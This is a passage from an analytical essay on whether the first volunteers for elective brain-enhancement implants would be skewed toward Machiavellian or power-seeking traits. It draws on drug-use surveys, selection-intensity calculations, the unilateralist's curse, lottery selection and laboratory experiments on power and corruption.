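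The users scored 0.64 SD higher than the non-users on Machiavellianism and about half an SD higher on impulsivity, novelty seeking and antisocial traits. They scored 0.32 SD higher on narcissism, but that difference could be due to chance. Users were worse at recognising emotions in pictures but no worse, and possibly slightly better, at working out what the characters in a film were thinking. Anna, the patient manipulator who wanted a promotion, would find it useful to be able to read people's intentions without much feeling for their emotions.

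Maier and colleagues also had both groups share real money. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because a player who wants to look generous has to give some up. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with a second player, who must accept the decision. Users gave the second player 10.3 points on average, while non-users gave 16.6, a difference of 0.55 SD. In another money-sharing game, users gave 17.0 points and non-users 19.0, a difference small enough to be chance.

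With so few users, the size of these differences is very uncertain, and the true difference in Machiavellianism could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2 SD. Maier and colleagues also made about forty comparisons of personality and social behaviour, of which about two would look significant by chance alone. Thirteen were significant, although several of these measured much the same thing. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but it might explain any single difference.

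The choice of participants could have distorted the results in either direction. Of the 94 users who contacted Maier and colleagues, only 25 ended up in the analysis. The study excluded people with psychiatric disorders or frequent use of other illegal drugs, which probably removed some of the most reckless users. But the people in the comparison group had almost never used stimulants, and they may be more cautious than the average person.

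The drug might also have changed the users' personalities. Maier and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had taken more of it didn't have more extreme scores. But with 25 users, only a correlation above about 0.5 would have met their threshold, so they could have missed a fairly large effect.

Even with these doubts, it would make sense for actual users of methylphenidate to have darker personalities than people who only say they would use an enhancement. Getting the drug without a prescription means buying it, borrowing it from a friend or misleading a doctor, which puts off people who like to follow rules, whatever they think of enhancement. The largest difference between the two groups, at 0.84 SD, was in disorderliness, a dislike of rules and routine. A licensed clinic wouldn't deter rule-followers in this way.

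Research on sport also suggests that dark traits matter more when an enhancement is against the rules. Mayor and colleagues cite a study of competitive athletes in which dark traits accounted for 29% of the variation in attitudes to doping. In their own study of enhancement drugs, the figure was 7%. The two studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests a drawback to banning elective implants, because the people who then went abroad or to an underground surgeon might be fewer than a legal clinic's customers but more like the users in Zurich.

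Impulsivity probably matters less for implants than for pills, because someone can take a tablet on a whim the night before an exam, but an operation would require months of tests and paperwork. Some of the users may also have had undiagnosed ADHD, which would make methylphenidate closer to a treatment than an enhancement for them. The users reported more ADHD symptoms than the non-users did, and five of the 25 might have met the criteria for a diagnosis.

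### From saying yes to signing up

Sattler and Schunck (2016), in *Associations Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Non-Medical Use*, analysed telephone interviews with 6,454 German employees. About 3% had taken prescription drugs without medical need to improve their thinking, and about 10% were willing to do so in future.

Both groups tended to be less conscientious and more neurotic than other employees. Openness, extraversion and agreeableness made no significant difference to either past use or willingness. Asking about willingness therefore seems to identify roughly the same kinds of people as asking about use. However, people who had already used the drugs were much more willing to take them again, so the two groups overlapped and were bound to be somewhat similar. Sattler and Schunck didn't measure dark traits. The closest trait they measured was agreeableness, and the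 fact that it had no clear effect is mild evidence against a strong link with callousness.

The result for neuroticism may not apply to implants. Anxious people might take a drug to cope with pressure at work but fear an operation. Paid volunteers for drug trials, who accept an unfamiliar medical risk, seem to be less neurotic than average.

The gap between 10% and 3% doesn't show how many willing people fail to act, because some of them may have had no way of getting the drugs and others may have taken them later. Sattler and Schunck cite a survey of German university teachers with a wider gap, in which more than 10% were willing but fewer than 1% had used such drugs. To find out how well willingness predicts use, researchers would have to ask people about it and then check years later what they had done, which none of these studies did.

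Stated willingness probably predicts the use of implants less well than the use of drugs. A mildly curious person can try a tablet, because it is cheap and wears off within a day, but is unlikely to have brain surgery. Grinschgl and colleagues warn that their ratings may reflect moral approval and curiosity as well as real intentions.

If stated willingness only weakly predicts behavior, personality would also predict behavior less well than it predicts willingness. Suppose people's ratings of an implant correlated at 0.5 with whether they later signed up for one. That figure may be too high, since nobody in the study could have the operation. If Machiavellianism affected signing up only through those ratings, its correlation of 0.20 with willingness would imply a correlation of 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10, with signing up.

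But Machiavellianism might also affect whether willing people go through with enhancement. A calculating person has good reason to wait until others have used a device for ten years and its effects on the brain are known, then buy an improved version. He also has a reason to hurry, because an advantage over rivals is worth most before they have it too. The studies can't show which reason would matter more, because the descriptions in Graz presented every method as already working, so participants didn't have to decide whether to try it before anyone else had.

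Some of the people in Graz who rejected the passive methods said they would reconsider if there were good research evidence. One expected to join if enhancement became normal, to avoid being left behind. People like this would be missing from the clinic's first ten volunteers, but they could make up a large share of its customers once implants were common. The average user's personality would then depend much less on who had been eager at the start.

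## How much a weak correlation changes a small first group

Grinschgl and colleagues found a small correlation, 0.20, between Machiavellianism and willingness in Graz. If half the adults in a city had an implant, a correlation of that size would put the average user only 0.16 SD above the average adult in Machiavellianism. The clinic's first ten volunteers are a much more unusual group, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of their skew. The same calculation works for the power motive or any other trait, once someone has measured its correlation with willingness.

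### The formula

Plant breeders have long used this arithmetic, because keeping only the tallest plants also changes any trait correlated with height.

Measure willingness and the trait in SDs from the average, and assume that the two are jointly normal. This means that each follows a bell curve and that a scatter plot of the two forms an oval cloud. People who are x SD above average in willingness then average r × x SD above the mean on the trait. If only the most willing fraction p of the population takes part, the average for the whole group is

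mean trait = r × i(p)

where i(p) is the group's average willingness. Breeders call i(p) the selection intensity. Mackay (2020), in *Selection intensity*, a manual for plant breeders, explains how to compute it: find the cut-off that separates the chosen fraction from everyone else, take the height of the bell curve at that point, and divide by p. For the most willing 1%, the cut-off is 2.326 SD above average and the curve's height there is 0.02665. Dividing by 0.01 gives 2.665. The figure is 1.755 for the top 10% and 3.367 for the top 0.1%.

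If the correlation is 0.20, the most willing 1% would average 0.53 SD (0.20 × 2.665) above the population mean in Machiavellianism. On the 1-to-9 scale used in Graz, that is a rise from 2.8 to about 3.4, which seems modest.

The share of people with very high scores changes more. In the whole population, 2.3% of people score more than 2 SD above the average. Scores vary almost as much within the group, with an SD of about 0.98 instead of 1. The same cutoff is therefore (2 − 0.53) / 0.98, or about 1.49, SDs above the group's own average, and 6.8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If s is the share in the group, the chance that ten members include at least one such person is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰.

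| Who takes part (r = 0.20) | i(p) | Rise in mean trait | Share more than 2 SD above average | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 21% |
| Most willing 10% | 1.755 | 0.35 SD | 4.7% | 38% |
| Most willing 1% | 2.665 | 0.53 SD | 6.8% | 50% |
| Most willing 0.1% | 3.367 | 0.67 SD | 8.8% | 60% |
| Most willing 0.001% | 4.48 | 0.90 SD | 13% | 75% |

The last row fits the clinic if all million adults in the city considered the offer and the ten keenest signed up. If the advertisement reached only a thousand people, the ten would be the most willing 1%. (Mackay gives a small correction for choosing ten from a pool of a thousand, which lowers i(p) from 2.665 to 2.649 and makes no practical difference.)

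Shrinking the group has less and less effect. Going from the top 10% to the top 0.001% makes the group ten thousand times smaller, but the rise in the average trait only goes from 0.35 to 0.90 SD. Mackay gives breeders a similar warning, noting that choosing the best one in a million instead of the best two raises the selection intensity by only 3%.

The size of the correlation matters more. Among the most willing 1%, a correlation of 0.10 would raise the share of people above 2 SD to only about 4%, and the chance of at least one such person among ten volunteers to 34%. With a correlation of 0.40, the share would be about 16% and the chance 82%. The data from Graz are too imprecise to show whether the correlation is closer to 0.10 or 0.40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33, which corresponds to a share of 3.5% to 12%.

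These figures support the conclusion that people with the trait would be overrepresented, but they are strong evidence against the conclusion that they would be the majority. For half of the most willing 1% to be more than 2 SD above average on the trait, the correlation between the trait and willingness would have to be about 0.75. Even for the most willing 0.001%, it would have to be about 0.45. The highest correlation in the surveys of attitudes to enhancement was 0.25, between a dark trait and approval of enhancement drugs in general.

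More extreme people would be overrepresented by a larger factor but would still be rare. About 0.13% of the population is more than 3 SD above average. Among the most willing 1%, the share would be about 0.6%, more than four times as high. But a group of ten drawn from that 1% would have only a 6% chance of including anyone that extreme.

Luck also matters a great deal in a group of ten. The average Machiavellianism score of ten volunteers from the most willing 1% would typically differ from the predicted 0.53 SD by about 0.3 SD. About one such group in 23 would score below the population average. If a clinic tested its first ten users and found nothing unusual, it would learn very little about the next thousand.

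### Noise in the questionnaires

Noise in the Graz questionnaires hides part of the link with willingness. To correct for it, statisticians divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.80 for Machiavellianism and 0.70 for willingness:

0.20 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.20 / 0.748 ≈ 0.27

With this correlation, about 9% of the most willing 1% would be more than 2 SD above average, and a group of ten from that 1% would have about a 62% chance of including at least one such person.

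The correction for noise assumes that the errors in the two questionnaires are unrelated. But some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would raise both of their scores and make the observed correlation too large. And if the correlation with actually signing up were only half the correlation with stated willingness, the difference would more than cancel the correction. So 0.20 seems a reasonable but rough middle estimate.

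### When the curve isn't a bell

The assumption of joint normality is harder to defend. Ratings of the implant in Graz averaged 2.31 with an SD of 1.33, and the lowest possible answer was 1. A bell curve with that average and SD would put about 16% of people below 1. In the second sample, Grinschgl and colleagues found that the ratings violated the assumption of normality and switched to a method that depends less on it.

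Machiavellianism scores were also bunched near the bottom of the scale. Someone 2 SD above the Graz average would score about 5.2, just past the midpoint, and would rate statements about manipulating others as about half true. So a person "more than 2 SD above average" may be much less frightening than that phrase suggests.

The shape of the relationship can matter more than the size of the correlation. Suppose that 2% of people are ruthless, that the rest are not ruthless at all, and that the ruthless are on average 1.43 SD keener on implants. The correlation between ruthlessness and willingness would again be 0.20, but ruthless people would make up about 32% of the most willing 1%, compared with 6.8% for a similarly rare trait in the bell-curve model. If Machiavellian people merely object to implants less strongly than others do, however, the most willing 1% might contain no larger a share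 of them than the population does.

A survey of 203 people can't distinguish between these cases, because the most willing 1% is only two people. Researchers would need to survey tens of thousands of people, or test people who had actually applied. Until they do, the figures in the table are best read as what a smooth, moderate link would produce.

### Several traits at once

Selecting people for willingness also shifts the group's average on every trait that correlates with willingness. Based on the other correlations from Graz, the most willing 1% would be 0.48 SD above average in narcissism, 0.24 SD above in psychopathy and 0.45 SD below in conscientiousness. The conscientiousness figure is doubtful because that correlation was weaker in the second sample. The largest shift would be in interest in science fiction, at 0.83 SD above average, and about 11% of the group would be more than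 2 SD above average in that interest.

When several traits are worrying, a volunteer is more likely to be extreme on at least one of them. Suppose two traits are unrelated to each other and each correlates at 0.20 with willingness. In the population, 4.5% of people are more than 2 SD above average on at least one of the two. Among the most willing 1%, about 13% would be. The danger might come only from people who are that high on both. They would be seven or eight times as common in this group as in the population, but still only about 0.4% of it. The dark traits tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower than 13% for at least one trait and higher than 0.4% for both.

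### The keenest person is rarely the most dangerous

Under the model, the most manipulative person in a city would almost certainly not be first in line for enhancement. In a city of a million, the most Machiavellian adult would be nearly 5 SD above average on the trait. With a correlation of 0.20, their expected willingness is only about 1 SD above average, and roughly one adult in six is more willing than that. Their chance of being among the ten most willing is only about 0.04%, though that is some forty times the chance of an adult drawn at random.

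Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why this happens with almost any correlation. Basketball players in the American professional league average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet thousands of taller American men don't play in it, because strength, agility and coordination matter too. Few people are extreme on any one factor, and those few will usually be ordinary on the others. There are many more people who are merely high on it, so some of them will happen to be high on the others as well, and they come out on top. (Lewis's essay gives an example in which someone 4 SD above average on one measure is expected to be 2 SD above on another. It says that this needs an R-squared of 0.5, but the correlation itself, r, is what has to be 0.5.)

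Willingness to have an elective implant also depends on many things. The ten keenest people in the city would probably combine curiosity, a liking for technology, enough money and little fear of surgery, perhaps with some ambition. Few would be extreme in any one of these.

### Pioneers who misjudge the danger

People are more willing to get the implant if they think it is safer or more useful than it is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each person can take a step that affects everyone. They assume that all members care only about the common good and that each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the step's value. They show that a harmful step still goes ahead if just one person overestimates its value by enough, which becomes more likely as the number of people who could take it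 grows.

Let V be the true value of the step, N the number of people who could take it, and F(x) the probability that a person's error is below x. The probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 1, a person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though the group's estimates aren't biased towards optimism on average. One of the paper's cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many others could have imported rabbits but hadn't.

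The first people to get elective implants tend to be those who have underestimated the harm. When a volunteer misjudges the danger to himself, the error resembles the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize wins the auction and pays too much. The unilateralist's curse applies to the effects on other people, for instance if the first few implants started a race that everyone else felt obliged to join.

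The selection formula shows how overconfident the first users could be. Suppose that an implant is worth −1 to a healthy adult, and that a thousand adults estimate its value with an error SD of 1. About 159 of them will think it worth having. The ten most optimistic will overestimate its value by about 2.65 on average, so they will expect a gain of 1.65 from an implant that will harm them.

In this example, people differ in willingness only because of their errors, so the correlation between error and willingness is 1. If errors accounted for half of the variation, the correlation would be 0.71 and the most willing 1% would still be too optimistic by about 1.9 SD, more than three times the shift in Machiavellianism. Half is a guess, but beliefs about safety seem to matter more than personality. In the British survey on magnetic brain stimulation, people's opinion of the technique predicted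 willingness far better than sensation seeking did. Those who thought it safe were largely right, but with an untried implant, nobody could yet tell who was well informed and who was overconfident.

A careful volunteer could allow for this, because if almost nobody else wants the operation, that is some evidence that he has misjudged it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under one set of assumptions, each of two people who can act alone should do so only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and each of four only if it looks higher than 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not afflict all agents, since those who know they are fallible will be more cautious. The mathematics is correct, but it seems optimistic to expect this caution from people who are keen to be first.

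Another objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that concession its main point. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only because it offset excessive deference to authority. Neither side has counted cases, so history doesn't settle much. The objection doesn't change the arithmetic, because pioneers can be overconfident on average even if some of them turn out to be right and everyone benefits.

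### Choosing by lot

An arbitrary rule for choosing who decides is enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, only the tallest person decides. With five people and a true value of −1, this lowers the probability of going ahead from 58% to 16%, because height is unrelated to optimism. Choosing the decider by lot would work equally well. But a clinic that draws lots among its volunteers doesn't get this benefit, because they have all already decided to go ahead.

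The same is true of personality. Suppose that 1% of the city's million adults, or 10,000 people, apply for ten implants, and that keenness to get one has a correlation of 0.20 with Machiavellianism. If the clinic takes the ten keenest applicants, perhaps because they queued overnight or offered the most money, they will average 0.90 SD above the population mean for Machiavellianism. If it draws ten by lot, they will on average match the applicant pool, at 0.53 SD above. The lottery removes the effect of being keener than other applicants, but not the effect of having applied. To bring the expected average down to the population mean, the clinic would have to draw from all the city's adults, including those who would refuse.

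Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public advise on policy, have the same problem. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2% to 5% of the people invited are willing to take part. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a table for animal breeders, gives selection intensities of 2.421 for 2% and 2.063 for 5%. If a trait correlated at 0.20 with willingness to serve, an equal-chance lottery among the volunteers would produce an assembly whose average on that trait was 0.4 to 0.5 SD away from the public's.

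Flanigan and colleagues propose a weighted lottery to undo this. The organisers give each volunteer a chance of selection proportional to 1/q, where q is that person's probability of volunteering, so the two cancel out. Suppose a clinic invites 1,000 highly Machiavellian people and 9,000 others, and 4% of the first group and 2% of the second apply. The pool then has 40 highly Machiavellian applicants and 180 others, so 18% of it is highly Machiavellian. Each applicant in the first group gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25, and each in the second gets 1/0.02 = 50. The total weights are 1,000 and 9,000, so on average 10% of the people chosen will be highly Machiavellian, the same share as among those invited.

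When organisers correct for a skewed pool of volunteers, the volunteers no longer have equal chances of being selected. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) look for chances that are as equal as possible while still giving a representative panel. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when organisers have to make this correction.

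A more serious problem for implants is estimating q, which nobody observes directly. Flanigan and colleagues estimate it by comparing volunteers' characteristics with survey data on the population. A clinic could do this for age, sex and education, which would remove whatever part of the skew is correlated with them. To correct for Machiavellianism itself, it would have to test the applicants, and manipulative ones could double their chances of selection by lying. The method also requires everyone to have some chance of volunteering, but many people would never accept brain surgery they didn't need, so no weighting can bring them into the group.

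A lottery might still affect how the winners behave, because people who know they were lucky may feel less entitled to power. Researchers have tested this idea on leaders in a laboratory.

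## Whether people who seek power misuse it more than others would

Leaders who know that luck put them in charge may behave better, but how much a clinic needs this remedy depends on premise 4, that people with the traits at issue are unsafe to empower. "Unsafe" here means that they would misuse power more than an average adult would in the same position. A volunteer who uses an implant to bully his colleagues doesn't meet that definition if an average adult with the same implant, under the same rules, would have bullied them just as much.

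A user might do harm because he has bad aims, such as ruining a rival. He might mean well but be reckless, for instance by letting an untested device make decisions about other people's money. Or power might change him, so that a considerate man becomes domineering after a few years of outthinking other people. Self-selection can make ill-intentioned or reckless people more common among early users, but it affects the harm that comes from being changed by power only if volunteers are easier to change than other people.

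### A price for breaking the rules

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, use a simple model that helps to separate character from the effect of power. A leader with a starting sum L decides how much to take, x, and gains l for each unit. The group accepts any amount up to n. Beyond that, the leader feels a psychological cost of c per unit, which shrinks as the leader's power, p, grows. The leader's benefit is

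U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

so the leader breaks the group's norm whenever l is greater than c(p).

In a simple example, guilt keeps three people with little power from breaking the norm unless they would gain more than $8, $6 and $4 respectively. More power lowers each threshold by $2. If the gain is $5, only the third person breaks the norm at first. With more power the second does too, and the two then behave identically, although the third still feels less guilt. If the gain is $3, only the third breaks the norm, and only after gaining power. If it is $10, all three break it from the start. In this model, personality affects who breaks the norm when the gain is large enough to tempt some people but not everyone.

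The model leaves out recklessness, because the leader knows exactly what each choice will do.

### Giving students power over money

People who are already corrupt may seek power, so corruption among real officials doesn't show what power did to them. Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by appointing leaders at random. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 Swiss business students became leaders, each with one or three anonymous followers in the same room, and decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A selfish option gave the leader 50 points more and the followers 60 fewer in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 points more and the followers 180 fewer.

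Of the leaders with one follower and no extra option, about 39% chose selfishly. The figure was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both. (These are estimates from a statistical model.)

Part of that increase may reflect greater temptation rather than a change in the leaders. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain. With three followers, the ordinary selfish option took only 20 points from each, so it may have seemed less unkind. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but reply that real power often works the same way, because an official who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer.

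Their second experiment is more useful here because they measured the students' personality and testosterone beforehand. When they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, only 3% picked the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages of five. After the first stage, 72 of them gained two more followers, and in the last stage they could also choose the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower throughout. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who had gained power.

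Leaders who scored higher on the honesty-humility part of the HEXACO questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start. But honesty had no detectable effect on how much extra power changed a leader's behaviour, and Bendahan and colleagues conclude that it "did not shield leaders" from corruption. Honesty still matters for deciding whom to empower, because if honest and dishonest leaders get worse by the same amount, the honest ones do less harm at every level of power.

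Extra power affected leaders 1 SD above average in testosterone more than twice as much as those 1 SD below. Mead (2018) suggests that narcissism may explain this, with power increasing a sense of entitlement most strongly in people with high testosterone. Men in the Swiss study had, on average, over five times as much testosterone as the women, and men in Graz were keener than women on passive enhancement. The first users of implants may therefore be somewhat more easily corrupted by power than most people. This inference depends on many steps, though, and nobody has measured testosterone in people who want an implant.

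Bendahan and colleagues didn't measure the dark triad, so the experiment can't show what a specifically Machiavellian leader would do.

### Would power corrupt anyone?

If power makes nearly everyone behave worse, a clinic could limit what the device lets people do instead of worrying about who volunteers. The Swiss results partly support this. Leaders who were 1 SD lower in honesty were about 0.33 SD more selfish at the start. The earlier calculation put the most willing 1% of adults 0.53 SD above average in Machiavellianism. If they are also 0.53 SD below average in honesty, they would be about 0.17 SD more selfish than average. If 39% of average people took the selfish option, about 46% of these volunteers would. Extra followers and options raised the share from 39% to 78%, a change more than five times as large as the 7-point difference between volunteers and average people.

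This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and assumes a bell curve. The 0.33 comes from a model that held other traits constant, including selfishness, so the true gap between volunteers and other people may be wider. The estimate also describes the average volunteer, while the same calculation gives about 65% for someone 2 SD below average in honesty. The objection therefore seems mostly right about typical volunteers but weaker for the rare extreme ones, who matter most if a single user could do great damage.

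The objection also assumes that power pushes everyone in the same direction. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, argues that power can change people but can also free them to act on traits they already have. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment that fit this second idea. Both looked at moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Feeling powerful went with more self-interested behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and with less in people with a strong one. If that is right, power makes some people behave better and others worse, so it matters a great deal who is selected.

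The Swiss experiment did not find that honesty gave such protection, but it had only 72 leaders who gained power and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Honesty is also a different trait from moral identity, and feeling powerful is different from controlling somebody's pay. Bendahan and colleagues criticise many earlier experiments for asking people only to imagine or remember having power, partly because participants may guess what the researchers expect.

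In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the number of followers and the number of ways to divide the money, as the Swiss experiments had. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning. This suggests that power can change how people think, as well as what they stand to gain.

Some well-known findings about power have failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that people who briefly held an expansive "power pose" had more testosterone and took more risks. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed neither change. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that remembering a time when they had power made people worse at taking someone else's perspective. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated that experiment and found no effect.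 These experiments used poses or memories of power, so the failed replications don't count directly against the money experiments. But Bendahan and colleagues cite the perspective-taking work as one reason to expect power to corrupt, so that part of their explanation is now weaker.

### Leaders who might lose their position

A desire for power might be harmful only in some circumstances. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) ran five experiments on whether leaders put their own position before their group's success. They measured participants' desire for dominance with statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going", and their desire for prestige with statements about being admired and asked for advice.

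*Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes the method in more detail. Some participants became leaders who directed their group's task and decided the other members' rewards. The researchers told some of these leaders that their position was secure and others that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, all members had equal authority. The experimenter then mentioned in passing that one member was especially good at the task.

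In one experiment, a group had to build a puzzle, and its leader chose who would give instructions, who would build and who would only keep time. Leaders who strongly wanted dominance tended to make a skilled member the timekeeper, but only if their own position was insecure. In other experiments, similar leaders excluded the skilled member or withheld useful information from the group. Most leaders served the group, however, and even those who wanted dominance stopped sabotaging it when it was competing with another group.

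*On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012) reports three further experiments. Dominant leaders with insecure positions chose to be near the group member who threatened them, apparently to keep watch, though this could look like friendliness to an outsider.

These results concern people who want power, so they are more relevant to implants than the Swiss results are. The first users' advantage would also be insecure, since a rival could buy the same device a year later. A user who wanted dominance would have good reason to prevent that, perhaps by lobbying for a ban on new implants once he had his own. If everyone could see that the advantage was temporary and nobody could prolong it, he would have less to protect.

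Maner and Mead estimated the effect of wanting dominance while holding the desire for prestige constant. In this line of research, the two desires correlated at about 0.30 to 0.65, so most people who strongly want one also want the other to some extent. Leaders who wanted prestige tended to welcome talented group members. Volunteers with a strong general power motive might therefore do less harm than the results for dominance suggest.

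### Leaders chosen by lot

*How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether choosing leaders by lottery makes them behave better. The researchers put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave them a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups the highest scorer became leader, in another third the leader was drawn by lottery from all six members, and in the rest the leader was drawn by lottery from the top three scorers. The last method copies one that the University of Basel introduced in 1718 to stop powerful families from controlling the choice of professors.

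Each leader then divided money in a game like the Swiss one. Berger and colleagues expected competition to make overconfident people conceited, where "overconfident" means that they overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows how many leaders made a selfish choice. Berger and colleagues report the counts for overconfident leaders, and the other two columns are derived from the overall rates in their statistical model.

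| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quiz score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that a lottery among the best candidates reduces hubris. That is true on their definition, which counts abuse of power only when the leader is overconfident. Overconfident leaders behaved much better after that lottery, but the other leaders behaved worse, so the total hardly changed and followers would have been about as badly off under any of the three methods. Berger and colleagues leave the behaviour of the other leaders to future research.

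The overconfident winners of the quiz took more than most other people thought they had earned. Berger and colleagues described the competition to another group, including how much better the leaders had scored, and only 4 of 56 people thought a selfish split was appropriate.

None of these leaders had asked to lead. Berger and colleagues point out that real competitions may also bring too many overconfident people into powerful positions, which their experiment couldn't test. The result gives little reason to think that the clinic's volunteers would behave better after getting their implants if they were chosen by lot.

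### Bold people as pioneers

A society might still want bold people to go first, even if they are a little less safe, because cautious people would never try anything dangerous and everyone else benefits from what the pioneers learn. Althaus and Baumann accept a version of this argument for dark traits. They say some narcissism and Machiavellianism may help entrepreneurs and politicians in certain situations.

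Berger and colleagues also asked participants in the Zurich experiment how willing they were to take risks. Among the 144 leaders, those more willing to take risks chose selfishly more often (r = 0.23, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.38). Each additional standard deviation of risk tolerance was associated with an increase of about ten percentage points in the chance of a selfish choice. So if the first implant users were 1.5 standard deviations above average in risk tolerance, about 45% of them would choose selfishly, compared with 29% of the Zurich leaders. This difference is larger than the one estimated from honesty, and risk tolerance is the trait that volunteers are most likely to have.

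The selfish option guaranteed the leader the money, so it involved no gamble. Risk-tolerant leaders may have chosen it because they cared less about breaking a norm. Greater ability didn't make up for this, since people who were more willing to take risks did slightly worse on the quiz (−0.13), although a quiz is a poor test of what makes a good pioneer.

However, a single question about risk doesn't distinguish between kinds of risk. People who volunteered to be infected with COVID-19 accepted danger to their own bodies but were less willing than others to take ethical risks, so they would probably have treated their followers well. The 45% figure applies only if implants attract people who tolerate risk in general.

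The argument about pioneers also conflates testing a device with gaining power from it, though a clinic could separate the two. A first patient helps others by risking his own body. Surgeons would learn as much about infection from a selfish patient as from a kind one, even if the device gave the patient no advantage over anyone. The need for brave test subjects is therefore a weak reason for giving bold people power.

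### Dangerous people who seem harmless

All this research depends on being able to tell who has which traits. The callous but self-controlled people whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous would understand the importance of hiding their traits, and might deliberately act against their real personality. Many dictators, for instance, presented themselves as selfless servants of a greater good and were often believed.

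Experienced politicians have misjudged people like this. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann admit that some such statements may have been diplomacy. The cases still show that ruthless people can seem trustworthy to those who deal with them. They are weaker evidence that hidden malevolence is the most dangerous kind, because there is no record of people who hid their malevolence and never did much harm.

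If Althaus and Baumann are right, questionnaires could give wrong results for the most dangerous people. Suppose that skilled deceivers make up 2% of adults but 6% of those who volunteer for an implant, and that the other volunteers are ordinary. Suppose also that the deceivers are 3 SD more callous than everyone else but answer as though they were 1 SD less callous. The volunteers' true average callousness would then be 0.12 SD above the population's, but the questionnaire would put it 0.04 SD below.

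That possibility is a good reason not to be too reassured by the near-zero correlations between psychopathy and willingness to enhance. But it could also explain away any reassuring result, so it needs independent evidence. Even games played for real money can't provide much, because a patient deceiver could easily give up a few dollars if he thought anyone was watching.

Better evidence would come from how people have treated others over many years, especially those who couldn't retaliate. Althaus and Baumann compare this to vetting for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. Researchers could conduct similar interviews about implant volunteers with the volunteers' consent, though the people they most needed to examine might refuse.

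### From a few dollars to great power

Leaders in the first Swiss experiment earned between about $12 and $21, and those in the second between $35 and $98. Results at these stakes are little direct evidence about someone who could dominate a company or a country. If 78% of business students take extra money from strangers, the game measures ordinary selfishness and can't identify the rare person who would do terrible things with much more power.

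Higher stakes could make people behave better or worse. In the model, more power increases what a leader can gain, but hurting people badly should also cause more guilt than taking a few dollars from them. Most people who would underpay a stranger in a laboratory would presumably refuse to have him beaten. Differences in character could therefore matter more when the possible harm is severe, because only people with very little conscience would be willing to cause it. The experiments can't confirm this, because it would be unethical to run them with severe harm.

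The laboratory leaders also ran no risk of being caught, and their followers couldn't object. Outside the laboratory, people resist dominant leaders. *Banding together to avoid exploitation* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies, with 1,246 people in all, in which followers trusted dominant leaders less, gossiped about them more and joined forces to resist or replace them. It also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whose analysis of 48 small societies found that groups acted together to remove an overly dominant leader in 80% of cases.

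This resistance works because leaders usually need other people, or are at least outnumbered by them. Someone whose implant made them think a little faster would still need colleagues and customers, who could restrain them much as they would a bad manager. An upload that could copy itself thousands of times might not need anyone else. Laboratory results may therefore overestimate the danger from modest enhancements, where followers could resist, and be more accurate for extreme ones, where they couldn't.

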